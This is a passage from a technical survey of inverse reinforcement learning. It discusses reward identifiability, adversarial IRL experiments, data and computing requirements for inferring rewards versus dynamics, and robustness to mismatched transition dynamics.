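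Adding a known incentive to an inferred reward can give correct predictions even when the inferred reward is wrong. In the fork example, where the ford succeeds 80% of the time, potential-based shaping produced a reward of 8 for taking the road, 6 for taking the ford and nothing for arriving. If someone offers a further 10 for reaching the goal, the road is worth $8+10=18$ under this reward and the ford is worth $6+0.8\times10=14$. The true reward gives the same two values. The shaping still cancels out because the dynamics have not changed.

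Rawat and Rust cite research from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new conditions are reliable even when the data do not identify the reward. The effect of the incentive above is one example, but the observer must know the incentive's amount to predict it. To predict the effect of doubling the goal's worth, the observer would need to know its present worth, which is zero under the shaped reward.

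### Keeping the old dynamics out of the reward

Rewards are harder to transfer to new dynamics because shaping that left the best policy unchanged under the old dynamics can change it under the new ones. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every transition model in a given set. The paper's method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is designed to learn such a reward from demonstrations in a single environment.

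The method trains a policy alongside a classifier that tries to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a|s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a learned function. The algorithm runs the policy, updates $f$ so that the classifier separates the two sets of steps better, and then improves the policy using $\log D-\log(1-D)$, or $f-\log\pi$, as its reward. It repeats this until the classifier can do no better than guess. At that point $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f(s,a,s')$ equals the logarithm of the expert's own choice probability.

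That logarithm is a poor reward to use when conditions change. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. At the fork, it gives $\log 0.88=-0.13$ for the road, $\log 0.12=-2.12$ for the ford and no reward for arriving. If a rope then makes the ford safe, these rewards still predict that the traveller will take the ford on 12% of trips, although the true share rises to 50%.

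Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $h$ can represent the value of being in each state, which depends on the old dynamics, so that $g$ can represent what the expert wants. After training, the observer discards $h$ and uses $g$ to train a policy in the new environment. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant.

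Their theorem on disentangled rewards has three conditions. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state, the learned reward must reproduce the expert's policy in the training environment, and the transitions must link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step. It always alternates between black and white, so a bonus for standing on black squares would not affect its choices. An observer could add any such bonus to the reward without making the fit worse. But if the rules changed to let the agent stand still, the bonus would make it stay on a black square. Letting the agent stand still during training would have linked the two colours and ruled out the bonus.

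The linking condition is too weak when transitions involve chance. If every action moves the agent to a random state, all the states are linked, but the expert has no reason to prefer any action, so nothing about the reward can be inferred from its behaviour. The proof assumes that all the states an action could lead to must have the same potential, but when transitions are random, only the average potential has to match across actions. Kang and colleagues likewise describe the method as proven only for deterministic transitions. Cao and colleagues give a condition for identifying a state-only reward that does cover random transitions.

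The method also loses its guarantee when rewards depend on actions. If $g$ depends on the action, the shaping can end up in $g$ instead of $h$. Fu and colleagues tested this in random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With a state-only $g$, the method recovered the true reward, and the resulting policy was optimal under new transitions. When $g$ also depended on the action, the method recovered a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random choice under new transitions.

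But a state-only $g$ cannot represent a true preference about actions, such as a dislike of effort. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the expert. This is probably because the usual reward for this task penalises large motor commands. An observer who lets the reward depend on actions can fit the old behaviour better, but has less reason to expect the reward to transfer.

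### An ant with two disabled legs

In their main test of new dynamics, Fu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The demonstrations came from an expert policy trained on a reward for running forwards. They then disabled and shrank the two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked.

For plain imitation, the researchers used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also trains a policy against a classifier but does not recover a reward. GAIL scored 1,359 on the healthy ant, close to the expert's 1,538. The researchers transferred its policy directly to the disabled ant. For the methods that infer a reward, they used that reward to train a new policy on the disabled ant. One of these methods was GAN-GCL, an adversarial form of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. The scores are averages over five runs.

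| Method | Training on the disabled ant | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, copied policy | None | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | With the inferred reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | With the inferred reward | −43.4 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state-only reward | With the inferred reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | With the true reward | 315.5 |

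With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl with its back legs. The healthy expert had run sideways, so the reward captured something more general than the expert's gait. But the ant scored only 41% of what it scored when trained the same way with the true reward.

The comparison with GAIL gives the inferred reward an advantage, because only the policies trained on an inferred reward had practised with the disabled legs. GAN-GCL had the same practice and still failed, but it had also done badly on the healthy ant, where it scored 461. A maze experiment is a better comparison. During training, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left, and in the test it had to go round on the right. The agent was trained again with each inferred reward, but it reached the goal consistently only with the state-only reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement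 learning. The state-action rewards encouraged it to take the old route, which was now blocked.

Later results on altered ants are mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the disabled-ant test with code from Fu and colleagues but could not match their results for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, so it compared its method with their published figures. The method in *oIRL* (2020) scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a different method and reported nearly expert scores in all five trials on an ant with its two front legs disabled. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied which policy-training algorithms and environments allow the reward to be separated from the dynamics.

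These experiments support the claim that a reward can remain useful after a change that makes a copied policy fail, but they do not show that the reward alone can predict the new behaviour. The ant learned its crawling gait by practising in a simulator that already included the disabled legs. An observer who had the reward but no such simulator would know that the ant should move forwards, but not what gait it would use.

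### Errors that cancel on average

GAIL belongs to a family of methods that match the expert's occupancy, which is how often the expert visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Kang and colleagues also place the Google Maps system in this family. They prove that perfect matching makes the Bellman error zero only on average. This error is the gap between an action's value and the value implied by the reward and next states.

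Suppose the expert spends 90% of its time on one state-action pair, where the error is −1, and 10% on another, where the error is 9. The average error is zero, but both action values are wrong, and so are any rewards the observer calculates from them. A pair the expert never visits has no weight in the average, so its error can be any size. Matching occupancy can therefore reproduce the expert's behaviour without giving action values that an observer can convert into rewards.

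Kang and colleagues propose an estimator called GLADIUS that tries to make the error zero at each relevant pair. It relies on an anchor, an action $a_0$ whose reward the observer already knows in every state. The estimator looks for action values that make the expert's choices probable and also keep the squared Bellman error for the anchor action small:

$$-\log\pi_Q(a|s)+\mathbf{1}[a=a_0]\Big(r(s,a_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,\big|\,s,a_0\big]-Q(s,a_0)\Big)^2$$

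The estimator averages this over the data. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[a=a_0]$ is 1 when the expert takes the anchor action and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy for the action values $Q$.

The average value of the next state is hard to obtain because each record contains only one outcome. If 80% of crossings at a ford lead to a goal worth 10 and the rest yield 0, the average is 8. Even with the correct action value, the squared error on single crossings averages 16. An estimator that simply minimised this error would count the river's randomness as error in $Q$.

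GLADIUS corrects for this with a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, which predicts the average value of the next state. It alternates between fitting $\zeta$ to the recorded outcomes and improving $Q$, after subtracting the part of the error that comes from chance. The reward is then

$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$$

The observer never has to estimate a full transition model, but $\zeta$ still summarises the consequences of each action. If the expert never took action $b$, $\zeta(s,b)$ is a guess based on other actions. Kang and colleagues define their problem only for states the expert can reach, because inferring rewards elsewhere is ill-posed. The algorithm in Kang's lecture note likewise recovers rewards only for state-action pairs with support in the data.

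One test uses a standard problem from economics, in which a bus company's manager decides in each period whether to maintain an engine or replace it. Maintenance costs 1 for each unit of mileage, and replacement costs 5. The manager usually replaces engines early. In the counts reported for 1,000 buses, the mileage stood at 9 or 10 in 83 periods, and the manager never chose maintenance in any of them.

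At a mileage of 10, the true cost of maintenance is 10. GLADIUS, which represents the action values with a neural network, estimated it at 9.4. Two methods that were given the transition probabilities, and the fact that the cost rises in proportion to mileage, both estimated 10.1. With data from only 50 buses, GLADIUS estimated 13.7 and the other two methods estimated 9.6 and 9.7. Those two could extrapolate from low mileage using the known relationship between cost and mileage, while GLADIUS had to extrapolate without it.

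The usual measure of accuracy, average error, is little affected by this weakness. It weights each reward by how often managers take the action, so costs at mileages where they always replace the engine hardly count. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS had an average error of 0.5%, slightly lower than the 0.6% and 0.7% of the two informed methods. IQ-Learn, an occupancy-matching method, had an average error of 113%, although such methods usually aim to find some reward that fits rather than the exact one.

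### Choosing among rewards that fit

When several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, an algorithm has to return one of them. Kim and colleagues point out that, without a further rule, the choice may depend on how the software breaks ties. One rule, which they credit to Lazzati and Metelli, is to take the centre of the set of rewards that fit. This makes the choice repeatable, but it adds no evidence about the untried actions.

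A demonstrator who tries those actions does add evidence, even if that demonstrator is not an expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the known limit on that demonstrator's shortfall, and scale the rewards, as Kim and colleagues do, so that they are never negative and sum to 1. Suppose the existing demonstrators have visited $m$ state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of its discounted time on other pairs. The new demonstrations are certain to rule out some rewards if

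$$\epsilon<\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

To see why, consider a reward of $1/m$ for every pair already visited and zero for all others. All the existing demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so their behaviour can't exclude it. The new demonstrator would lose $\alpha/m$ by spending time on the other pairs. If the observer knows that the new demonstrator's true loss is smaller than $\alpha/m$, it can rule out this reward.

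The condition can be hard to meet. If the earlier demonstrations cover 50 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 10% of its time on other pairs, the observer must know that the demonstrator is within 0.002 of the best policy. No policy can score more than $1/m=0.02$ under the reward in question, so the permitted loss is a tenth of that bound. Kim and colleagues give this only as a sufficient condition, and less accurate demonstrators can sometimes narrow the set too.

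## How much data each approach needs as parameters multiply

Larger problems have more states and actions that the demonstrations may not cover. They also have more unknown parameters, and the number grows much faster for the dynamics than for the cost function. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a policy has $n(k-1)$ free parameters, an unrestricted cost function has $nk$, and an unrestricted transition model has $nk(n-1)$.

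| | 25 states, 4 actions | 50 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 75 | 150 |
| Reward | 100 | 200 |
| Transition model | 2,400 | 9,800 |

Choices alone cannot determine that many transition probabilities. Even with a known reward and unlimited records of the expert's choices in the smaller world, the observer learns only the 75 numbers in the policy, which give at most 75 constraints on 2,400 unknowns. Each further known goal can add up to 75 more constraints. The observer would therefore have to watch the expert pursue at least 32 goals in the smaller world and 66 in the larger one.

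### What a recorded step reveals

Inferring dynamics is easier than the raw parameter count suggests, because the observer usually also sees where each action led. Each recorded step is a direct sample from the transition model but doesn't show the reward. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the standard error of an estimated transition probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p=0.8$ and $N=100$, this is 0.04.

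The observer may not need every probability either. An action's value depends on the dynamics only through the average value of the next state. For a given value function, 100 visits to a state-action pair are enough to estimate this average with a standard error of at most 5% of the function's range, however many next states are possible. At 100 visits per pair, the 25-state world needs 10,000 recorded steps and the 50-state world needs 20,000. A model that has to be reliable for every goal at once needs more data. With 25 states, 600 visits per pair are enough to guarantee that the absolute errors in a pair's probabilities add up to no more than 0.2 on average, for a total of 60,000 steps. With 50 states, 1,225 visits per pair are enough, for a total of 245,000.

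Experts visit some states more often than others. At the fork, only 12% of trips use the ford, so the observer needs about 833 trips to see 100 crossings. After that many trips, the standard error is about 0.11 for the gap in value between the two routes and 0.04 for $p$. If the traveller knows the real odds, the cost of the ford is $c=10p-6$, so an error of 0.04 in $p$ becomes an error of 0.4 in $c$. More than 90% of the variance in the estimated cost comes from the dynamics, even though $p$ is their only unknown probability.

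Structure in the problem can reduce the number of parameters in either the cost function or the dynamics. On a grid, a move ends in the same square or one of its four neighbours, so each state-action pair has at most four free probabilities. That makes at most 400 for 25 squares and 800 for 50. Sharing models between similar squares reduces the number further. Herman and colleagues' navigation test did this and had 45 transition parameters and two reward weights. In the Google Maps study, by contrast, the cost function had 360 million parameters, and there were no transition parameters to estimate.

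Structure matters most when the state consists of continuous quantities. Rawat and Rust explain that dividing each of $d$ variables into $N$ points produces $N^d$ states, which the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, the four variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Ten points for each variable give 10,000 states, and with three possible pushes an unrestricted transition model would have about 300 million free numbers. But while the pole is nearly upright, each variable's next value is close to a weighted sum of the four current values and the force on the cart, so 20 coefficients are enough to approximate the dynamics.

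### Giving a learner a head start

In experiments from 1996, Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* used this cart and pole to study which part of a learning program gains most from a demonstration. Schaal gave the program the reward and fitted its policy, its value function or its model of the dynamics to demonstrations before it started practising.

The harder of the two simulated tasks was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The program had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up enough momentum without overshooting. A teacher supplied five successful demonstrations. In the first experiment, the program learned a value function from real attempts only. Priming the policy with the demonstrations let the program swing the pendulum up straight away, but the program still took as long as an unprimed one to learn to balance it. Priming the value function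 brought no lasting benefit. Schaal explains that learning an accurate value function requires dense exploration of the states and actions, and that the demonstrations covered only a small part of them.

Priming the dynamics model did not speed up this kind of learning either, because learning the value function was the slow part. The model became useful when the program also used it to practise, running five simulated attempts after each real one. With a primed model, the program then needed only two or three real attempts to swing the pendulum up and keep it balanced.

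On the easier task of balancing a pole on a cart, every method benefited from the demonstration, and the program succeeded on its first attempt. The demonstration lasted 30 seconds at 60 records a second, which gives 1,800 records for 20 coefficients.

Schaal then repeated the balancing task with a real robot arm that watched a person through two cameras. Copying the person's policy was risky because people balance a pole partly with internal information that a camera cannot record, and a policy fitted without it might drop the pole. The pole's motion was easier to model. After a 30-second demonstration, the robot learned to balance the pole in one attempt, instead of the 10 to 20 it needed without one. This worked with many poles and with demonstrations from various people in the laboratory.

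These results show that a little data can be enough for a useful dynamics model, at least for systems with two or four variables. But Schaal's program fitted its model to the recorded motion, with each command as an input and the next state as the output, rather than inferring dynamics from an expert's choices. It would have learned just as much from a clumsy demonstrator who visited the same states. Inverse Transition Learning also uses the expert's choice of one action over another, and the 1996 experiments do not test whether that reduces the data needed.

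### Inferring preferences without a transition model

An observer who wants only the reward may be able to skip the transition model altogether. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The action value is then

$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot h(s,a)+g(s,a)$$

where $h$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$, and $g$ is the corresponding total for the random shocks to its future choices. The feature totals satisfy

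$$h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big]$$

The records come from the agent's own behaviour, so each pair of consecutive steps is a sample of what the right-hand side averages over. The simplest version of the method approximates each component of $h$ by a weighted sum $\omega\cdot b(s,a)$ of chosen functions $b$, such as powers of the state variables. It finds the weights by solving

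$$\Big[\sum_t b_t\,(b_t-\gamma\,b_{t+1})^{\top}\Big]\,\omega=\sum_t b_t\,\phi_t$$

where $b_t$ and $\phi_t$ are the values at step $t$. With 16 functions, this is a set of 16 linear equations. The method estimates $g$ in a similar way, using the observed choice frequencies. The only unknown left in the softmax choice rule is then $\theta$, which the observer can fit by standard methods. No transition probability appears at any stage.

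Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, had already used the same kind of equations to infer rewards. They compared their algorithms with several that knew the dynamics, on three problems including the card game blackjack. Their algorithms beat most of the others. The exception was a method that builds its own reward features, which did better on the problem with the most features.

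Adusumilli and Eckardt accept that their method, which skips the transition model, is less precise than full likelihood when the transitions follow a known formula with a limited number of unknown parameters. Full likelihood fits the reward and the transitions together, but they say economists rarely use it. Economists usually use the two-stage approach that Herman and colleagues criticise, which estimates the transitions first.

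The two-stage approach is more precise than temporal-difference estimation when the transitions are fully known, but it loses precision as the formula for the transitions gains parameters, and eventually becomes the less precise of the two. If the states are continuous and the observer assumes no formula, the two-stage approach's error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents does not halve the error. Temporal-difference estimation keeps the $1/\sqrt n$ rate if the observer adds a correction for errors in $h$ and $g$. Adusumilli and Eckardt argue for this ranking theoretically and do not run a simulation in which the formula becomes steadily more complex.

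### Seven preferences and 15,552 states

Adusumilli and Eckardt's main simulation concerns a firm that decides each period whether to enter a market. Seven parameters determine its profits, fixed costs and entry costs. The state consists of five continuous variables, such as the firm's productivity, and whether the firm was in the market in the previous period. To generate the data, they gave each continuous variable six possible values, which makes 15,552 states. An unrestricted transition model for these states and two actions would have about 484 million free parameters. The process behind the data is far simpler, because each of the five variables depends only on its own previous value, through two coefficients.

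Each simulated dataset covered 3,000 firms for two periods, so it contained one transition per firm. The table shows averages over 1,000 datasets. The error is the mean squared error summed over the seven parameters.

| Method | Error | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference, weighted sums | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Temporal-difference, weighted sums, with correction | 0.105 | 3.70 |
| Temporal-difference, random forests | 0.067 | 44.69 |
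| Temporal-difference, random forests, with correction | 0.097 | 76.55 |
| Euler equations | 0.068 | 0.99 |
| Coarse grid, transitions estimated by counting | 1.109 | 0.94 |

Random forests, which average many decision trees, save the observer from choosing the functions $b$. The Euler-equation method did about as well in far less time, but the version tested works only when the agent's last action is the only part of the state it can affect. That is true of this firm, but not of a doctor treating a patient. The correction required by the theory slightly increased the error here, because there was little bias to remove and the correction involves splitting the data in half.

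The method that counts transitions had more than ten times the error of the others. It had to reduce the market conditions to 16 combinations of "high" and "low", because a finer grid left too many cells empty. This coarse grid also discards most of the information about profits, so the large error reflects the crude categories as well as the difficulty of estimating transitions. A two-stage estimator that used the correct ten coefficients would have been a more informative comparison, but the simulation did not include one.

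A second simulation, of five firms competing to enter markets, shows how extra parameters require more data. Adusumilli and Eckardt approximated $h$ and $g$ with polynomials of about 12, 20 or 30 terms. The error rose from 0.41 with the shortest polynomial to 0.54 with the longest when there were 1,000 markets, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 when there were 3,000.

The saving in data may also be temporary, because an observer who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions may still have to estimate the transition model after inferring the preferences. Adusumilli and Eckardt reply that the new conditions often involve different transitions, so estimating the old ones would not have helped.

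Both simulations infer preferences, and none of the experiments described so far compares inferring a cost with inferring dynamics as the same problem grows. Such an experiment would use one expert and one set of demonstrations, and add states or features in stages. At each stage, it would compare an observer who knows the dynamics and infers the cost with one who knows the cost and infers the dynamics. Benac and colleagues tested Inverse Transition Learning on three different problems with 15, 25 and 36 states, a range too narrow to show how the need for data grows.

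### How many demonstrations a reward needs

Mathematical guarantees exist for inferring a reward when the learner has access to the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, learned from $n$ complete demonstrations. The number of states can be infinite, as long as the number of features is finite. An unrestricted reward is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so 25 states and four actions give $d = 100$.

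Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much further the learned behaviour is from the expert's than the closest behaviour any reward of the assumed form could produce. Earlier bounds on this excess in inverse reinforcement learning shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so reducing the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations. They prove a rate of $1/n$, under which it takes ten times as many. The squared error in the reward weights also falls as $1/n$, and they show that no method can improve on this rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the expert's reward has the assumed form.

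This result's error measure does not count changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same, so a small error does not mean that the observer has identified the reward. Behaviour cloning already had a comparable $1/n$ guarantee for a closely related error measure, so the rate itself is not an advantage of inferring a reward. Inferring a reward can still require less data if the reward has fewer parameters than the policy.

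*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this analysis to a learner that chooses the dynamics for each demonstration and wants a reward that works under all the available ones. It measures the information available from dynamics $P$ by a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, which describes how sensitive the best policy under $P$ is to small changes in the reward weights. If $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the total information after $k$ rounds, the version used in the experiments next picks the dynamics with the largest

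$$\log\det\big(I+\mathcal{H}_k^{-1}\mathcal{H}_P\big)$$

This is large when $P$ would reveal parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The learner needs a rough estimate of the reward to calculate these matrices, so it first tries all the available dynamics in turn in a warm-up phase.

After the warm-up, the paper guarantees that the worst loss from using the inferred reward, over all the available dynamics, is at most roughly

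$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{N}$$

where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal between them. The other factor, $d_\star$, also accounts for randomness in the demonstrations, and in a deterministic world it is proportional to $d_U$. If every state-action pair has its own reward, $d_U$ can be nearly as large as the number of pairs. Doubling the number of states can then quadruple the number of demonstrations that the guarantee requires, although the reward itself has only twice as many parameters.

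The number of available dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but does not appear in this formula. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the dynamics, their number replaces $d_U$ in the guarantee. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee only when there are more dynamics than independent parts of the reward to learn.

In the experiments, active choice helped even where this was probably not the case. One test used 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and five actions, so the reward had 245 parameters. With no warm-up, active choice did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. Each demonstration lasted 100 steps, so 20 of them contained 2,000 choices. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding.

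Another test used random worlds with 20 states and five actions, and ten sets of dynamics, with some pairs far more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tried each method on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The worst loss was 0.126 for active choice without a warm-up and 0.196 for taking turns. When all the demonstrations came from a single set of dynamics, an inferred reward did worse (0.244) than a policy copied by behaviour cloning (0.200). The reward's supposed advantage under new conditions therefore depended on the variety of the demonstrations as well as their number.

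For new dynamics, the guarantee includes a second term that does not shrink with more demonstrations. This term represents parts of the reward that matter under the new dynamics but cannot be inferred from behaviour under any of the available ones. The guarantee also does not count the data needed to learn the dynamics, because the learner can plan and simulate in every available environment from the start.

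### Computing time

A method that needs few demonstrations may still need a lot of computing. Rawat and Rust note that one step of value iteration, which updates the value of every state once, takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Calculating the exact value of a policy takes about $|S|^3$. With four actions, going from 25 to 50 states raises the operations for a value iteration step from 2,500 to 10,000, and for an exact policy value from about 16,000 to 125,000. Methods that solve the planning problem again for each new guess at the cost or the dynamics repeat this work many times.

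In some methods, more parameters also mean more computation. Herman and colleagues' gradient has a separate set of equations for each parameter, so an unrestricted transition model with 2,400 parameters would need 24 times as many sets as a reward with 100. Benac and colleagues avoid this by holding the value function fixed while they solve for the whole transition model at once.

Extra computing can sometimes replace data. The pendulum program needed fewer real attempts because it ran five simulated ones after each real one. In the market-entry simulation, random forests reduced the error by a quarter compared with weighted sums, using the same data but about 135 times as much computing time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise uses heavy computing to limit the number of demonstrations needed. In each round, its algorithm adjusts the reward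 100 times, and each adjustment requires solving a planning problem for every environment chosen so far. This is practical for a 49-cell maze, but the paper leaves larger problems to future work.

How an observer sets up the problem also affects how hard it is to solve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the entropy-based method of matching features is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at an inferior solution. Maximising the probability of the expert's choices gives the same answer with unlimited data, but when transitions involve chance, the problem is generally not convex, and it is unclear whether any algorithm can solve it efficiently.

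## What prior knowledge of the dynamics contributes

Transition probabilities usually make up most of the unknowns, so an observer who knows something about them in advance needs far less data. The table lists the kinds of prior knowledge from strongest to weakest.

| What the observer starts with | What the observer can infer | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The reward, from choices alone, up to shaping | The reward absorbs the error wherever the false rule applies |
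| A simulator | A reward, and a policy that has practised with it | The policy relies on outcomes that do not occur in reality |
| A formula with a few unknown numbers | Reward and dynamics together, sometimes for actions never demonstrated | More data make the wrong answer more precise |
| Separate records of transitions | The reward, wherever the records reach | The inferred reward fits the place or period the records came from |
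| The assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct | The agent's beliefs, from recorded outcomes | The agent's mistakes look like preferences |
| Nothing | A policy to copy, or a reward that only restates it | There is no assumption to be false, but also no way to predict behaviour under new dynamics |

Even exact rules may specify only part of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that the next position in a game of chess depends on the opponent's reply, and nobody knows the probability of each reply. Programs that learn chess avoid this problem by playing against themselves.

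A simulator doesn't give the probabilities of outcomes, but it can generate millions of outcomes, and nobody gets hurt when a half-trained policy makes a bad decision. A simulator is even more useful if the observer can change its settings. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driving simulator with different road conditions. Watching the same driver on dry and icy roads helps to separate the driver's preferences from the limits imposed by the road.

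More data do not correct a wrong formula. If an observer uses one model for both a wood and a swamp, more data will give a more precise estimate of an average that fits neither terrain.

### Assuming that the agent is right

Rational expectations is the assumption that the agent's beliefs match reality. Unlike the other kinds of prior knowledge, it is about the agent's beliefs rather than the dynamics themselves. An observer who makes this assumption takes the traveller at the fork to know the river's real odds, but learns nothing about the river. The tennis servers described earlier suggest that the assumption can fail even for experts with years of practice.

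The assumption is easy to overlook in methods that have no explicit transition model. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers decide whether to continue partly by guessing what the next episode will be like, and nobody knows how to write down a transition model for the text of a chapter. The study used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which needs only the recorded sequence of episodes. It also assumed that a reader who stops receives zero reward from then on, which fixes the shaping term.

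They concluded that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones. The method treats the episodes that followed as a fair sample of what readers expected. If readers were too optimistic about the next episode, the method would attribute some of that optimism to a taste for the current one. This error would be mostly harmless if prices changed, but might not be if the order of the episodes changed.

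### How errors in the dynamics reach the reward

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound on the damage that an estimated transition model $\hat P$ can do. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends an earlier result for one agent to several. For every reward $r$ that explains the behaviour under the real dynamics, some reward $\hat r$ explains it under the estimated ones and satisfies

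$$|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|\le\gamma\sum_{s'}\Big|V(s')\big[P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big]\Big|$$

The full bound has another term, for cases where the observer wrongly thinks the expert sometimes takes an action. At the fork, reaching the goal is worth 10 and failing is worth nothing. If the ford succeeds 80% of the time and the observer thinks it never fails, the right-hand side is $10\times0.2=2$. This equals the error we found earlier, when the observer inferred a cost of 4 instead of 2.

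So a small error in the dynamics need not cause a large error in the reward. But the bound guarantees only that at least one of the rewards that fit is close to the true reward, and an algorithm may return a different one.

### Learning from an expert in a different environment

The expert and the learner may also face different dynamics, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in another model of car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculate how much this can cost. Their learner knows its own dynamics $T^L$ but not the expert's dynamics $T^E$. It uses maximum causal entropy inference to match how often the expert visits each state. They measure the mismatch at the state and action where it is largest:

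$$d=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T^L(s'|s,a)-T^E(s'|s,a)\big|$$

If rewards depend only on the state and never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, the learner's loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d$$

compared with a learner whose expert faced the same dynamics. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, so that no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. If 5% of the probability goes to different states, then $d=0.1$ and the bound is 9. With $\gamma=0.99$, a shift of just 1% gives a bound of 198, when the largest possible difference is 200. The guarantee is therefore nearly empty for long tasks unless the two environments are almost identical.

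Viano and colleagues use a small example to argue that the bound is tight. One action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and another leads to a bad state, which gives −1. The good action fails 10% of the time in the expert's world, leading to the bad state, but never fails in the learner's. To visit each state as often as the expert does, the learner has to choose the bad action 10% of the time.

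As a result, the learner loses 1.8 out of a possible 9 at $\gamma=0.9$. The example proves that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the loss here is a tenth of the bound, which is 18.

Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst move available. The algorithm alternates between solving the game between learner and opponent and adjusting the reward so that their combined visits match the expert's. At the end, it discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. In the example, an opponent that acts 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can always choose the good action and loses nothing.

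This works perfectly only because the opponent's strength equals the expert's failure rate. In general, the bound Viano and colleagues can prove for the robust method is looser than the one for the standard method, with an extra term that grows with the opponent's strength. But when the learner has no policy that matches the expert's visits, which can happen when the two worlds differ, the robust method can have the better guarantee.

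Experiments in five grid environments compared the robust method with the standard one. In one environment, the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects, and a neural network had to learn it. Each move had a set probability of sending the agent to a random square, ranging from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The standard method did worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed closer to the best possible performance. The robust method was sometimes slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise, because its precautions were unnecessary there. A version of the robust method for continuous states also outperformed its standard counterpart.

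The main results show the best of four opponent strengths for each environment. A user would have to choose the strength in advance, so these results overstate how well the method would do in practice. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics, so some prior knowledge is still necessary. The scores also measure only the learner's performance, not whether the inferred reward is right.

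### When a small error can ruin the inferred reward

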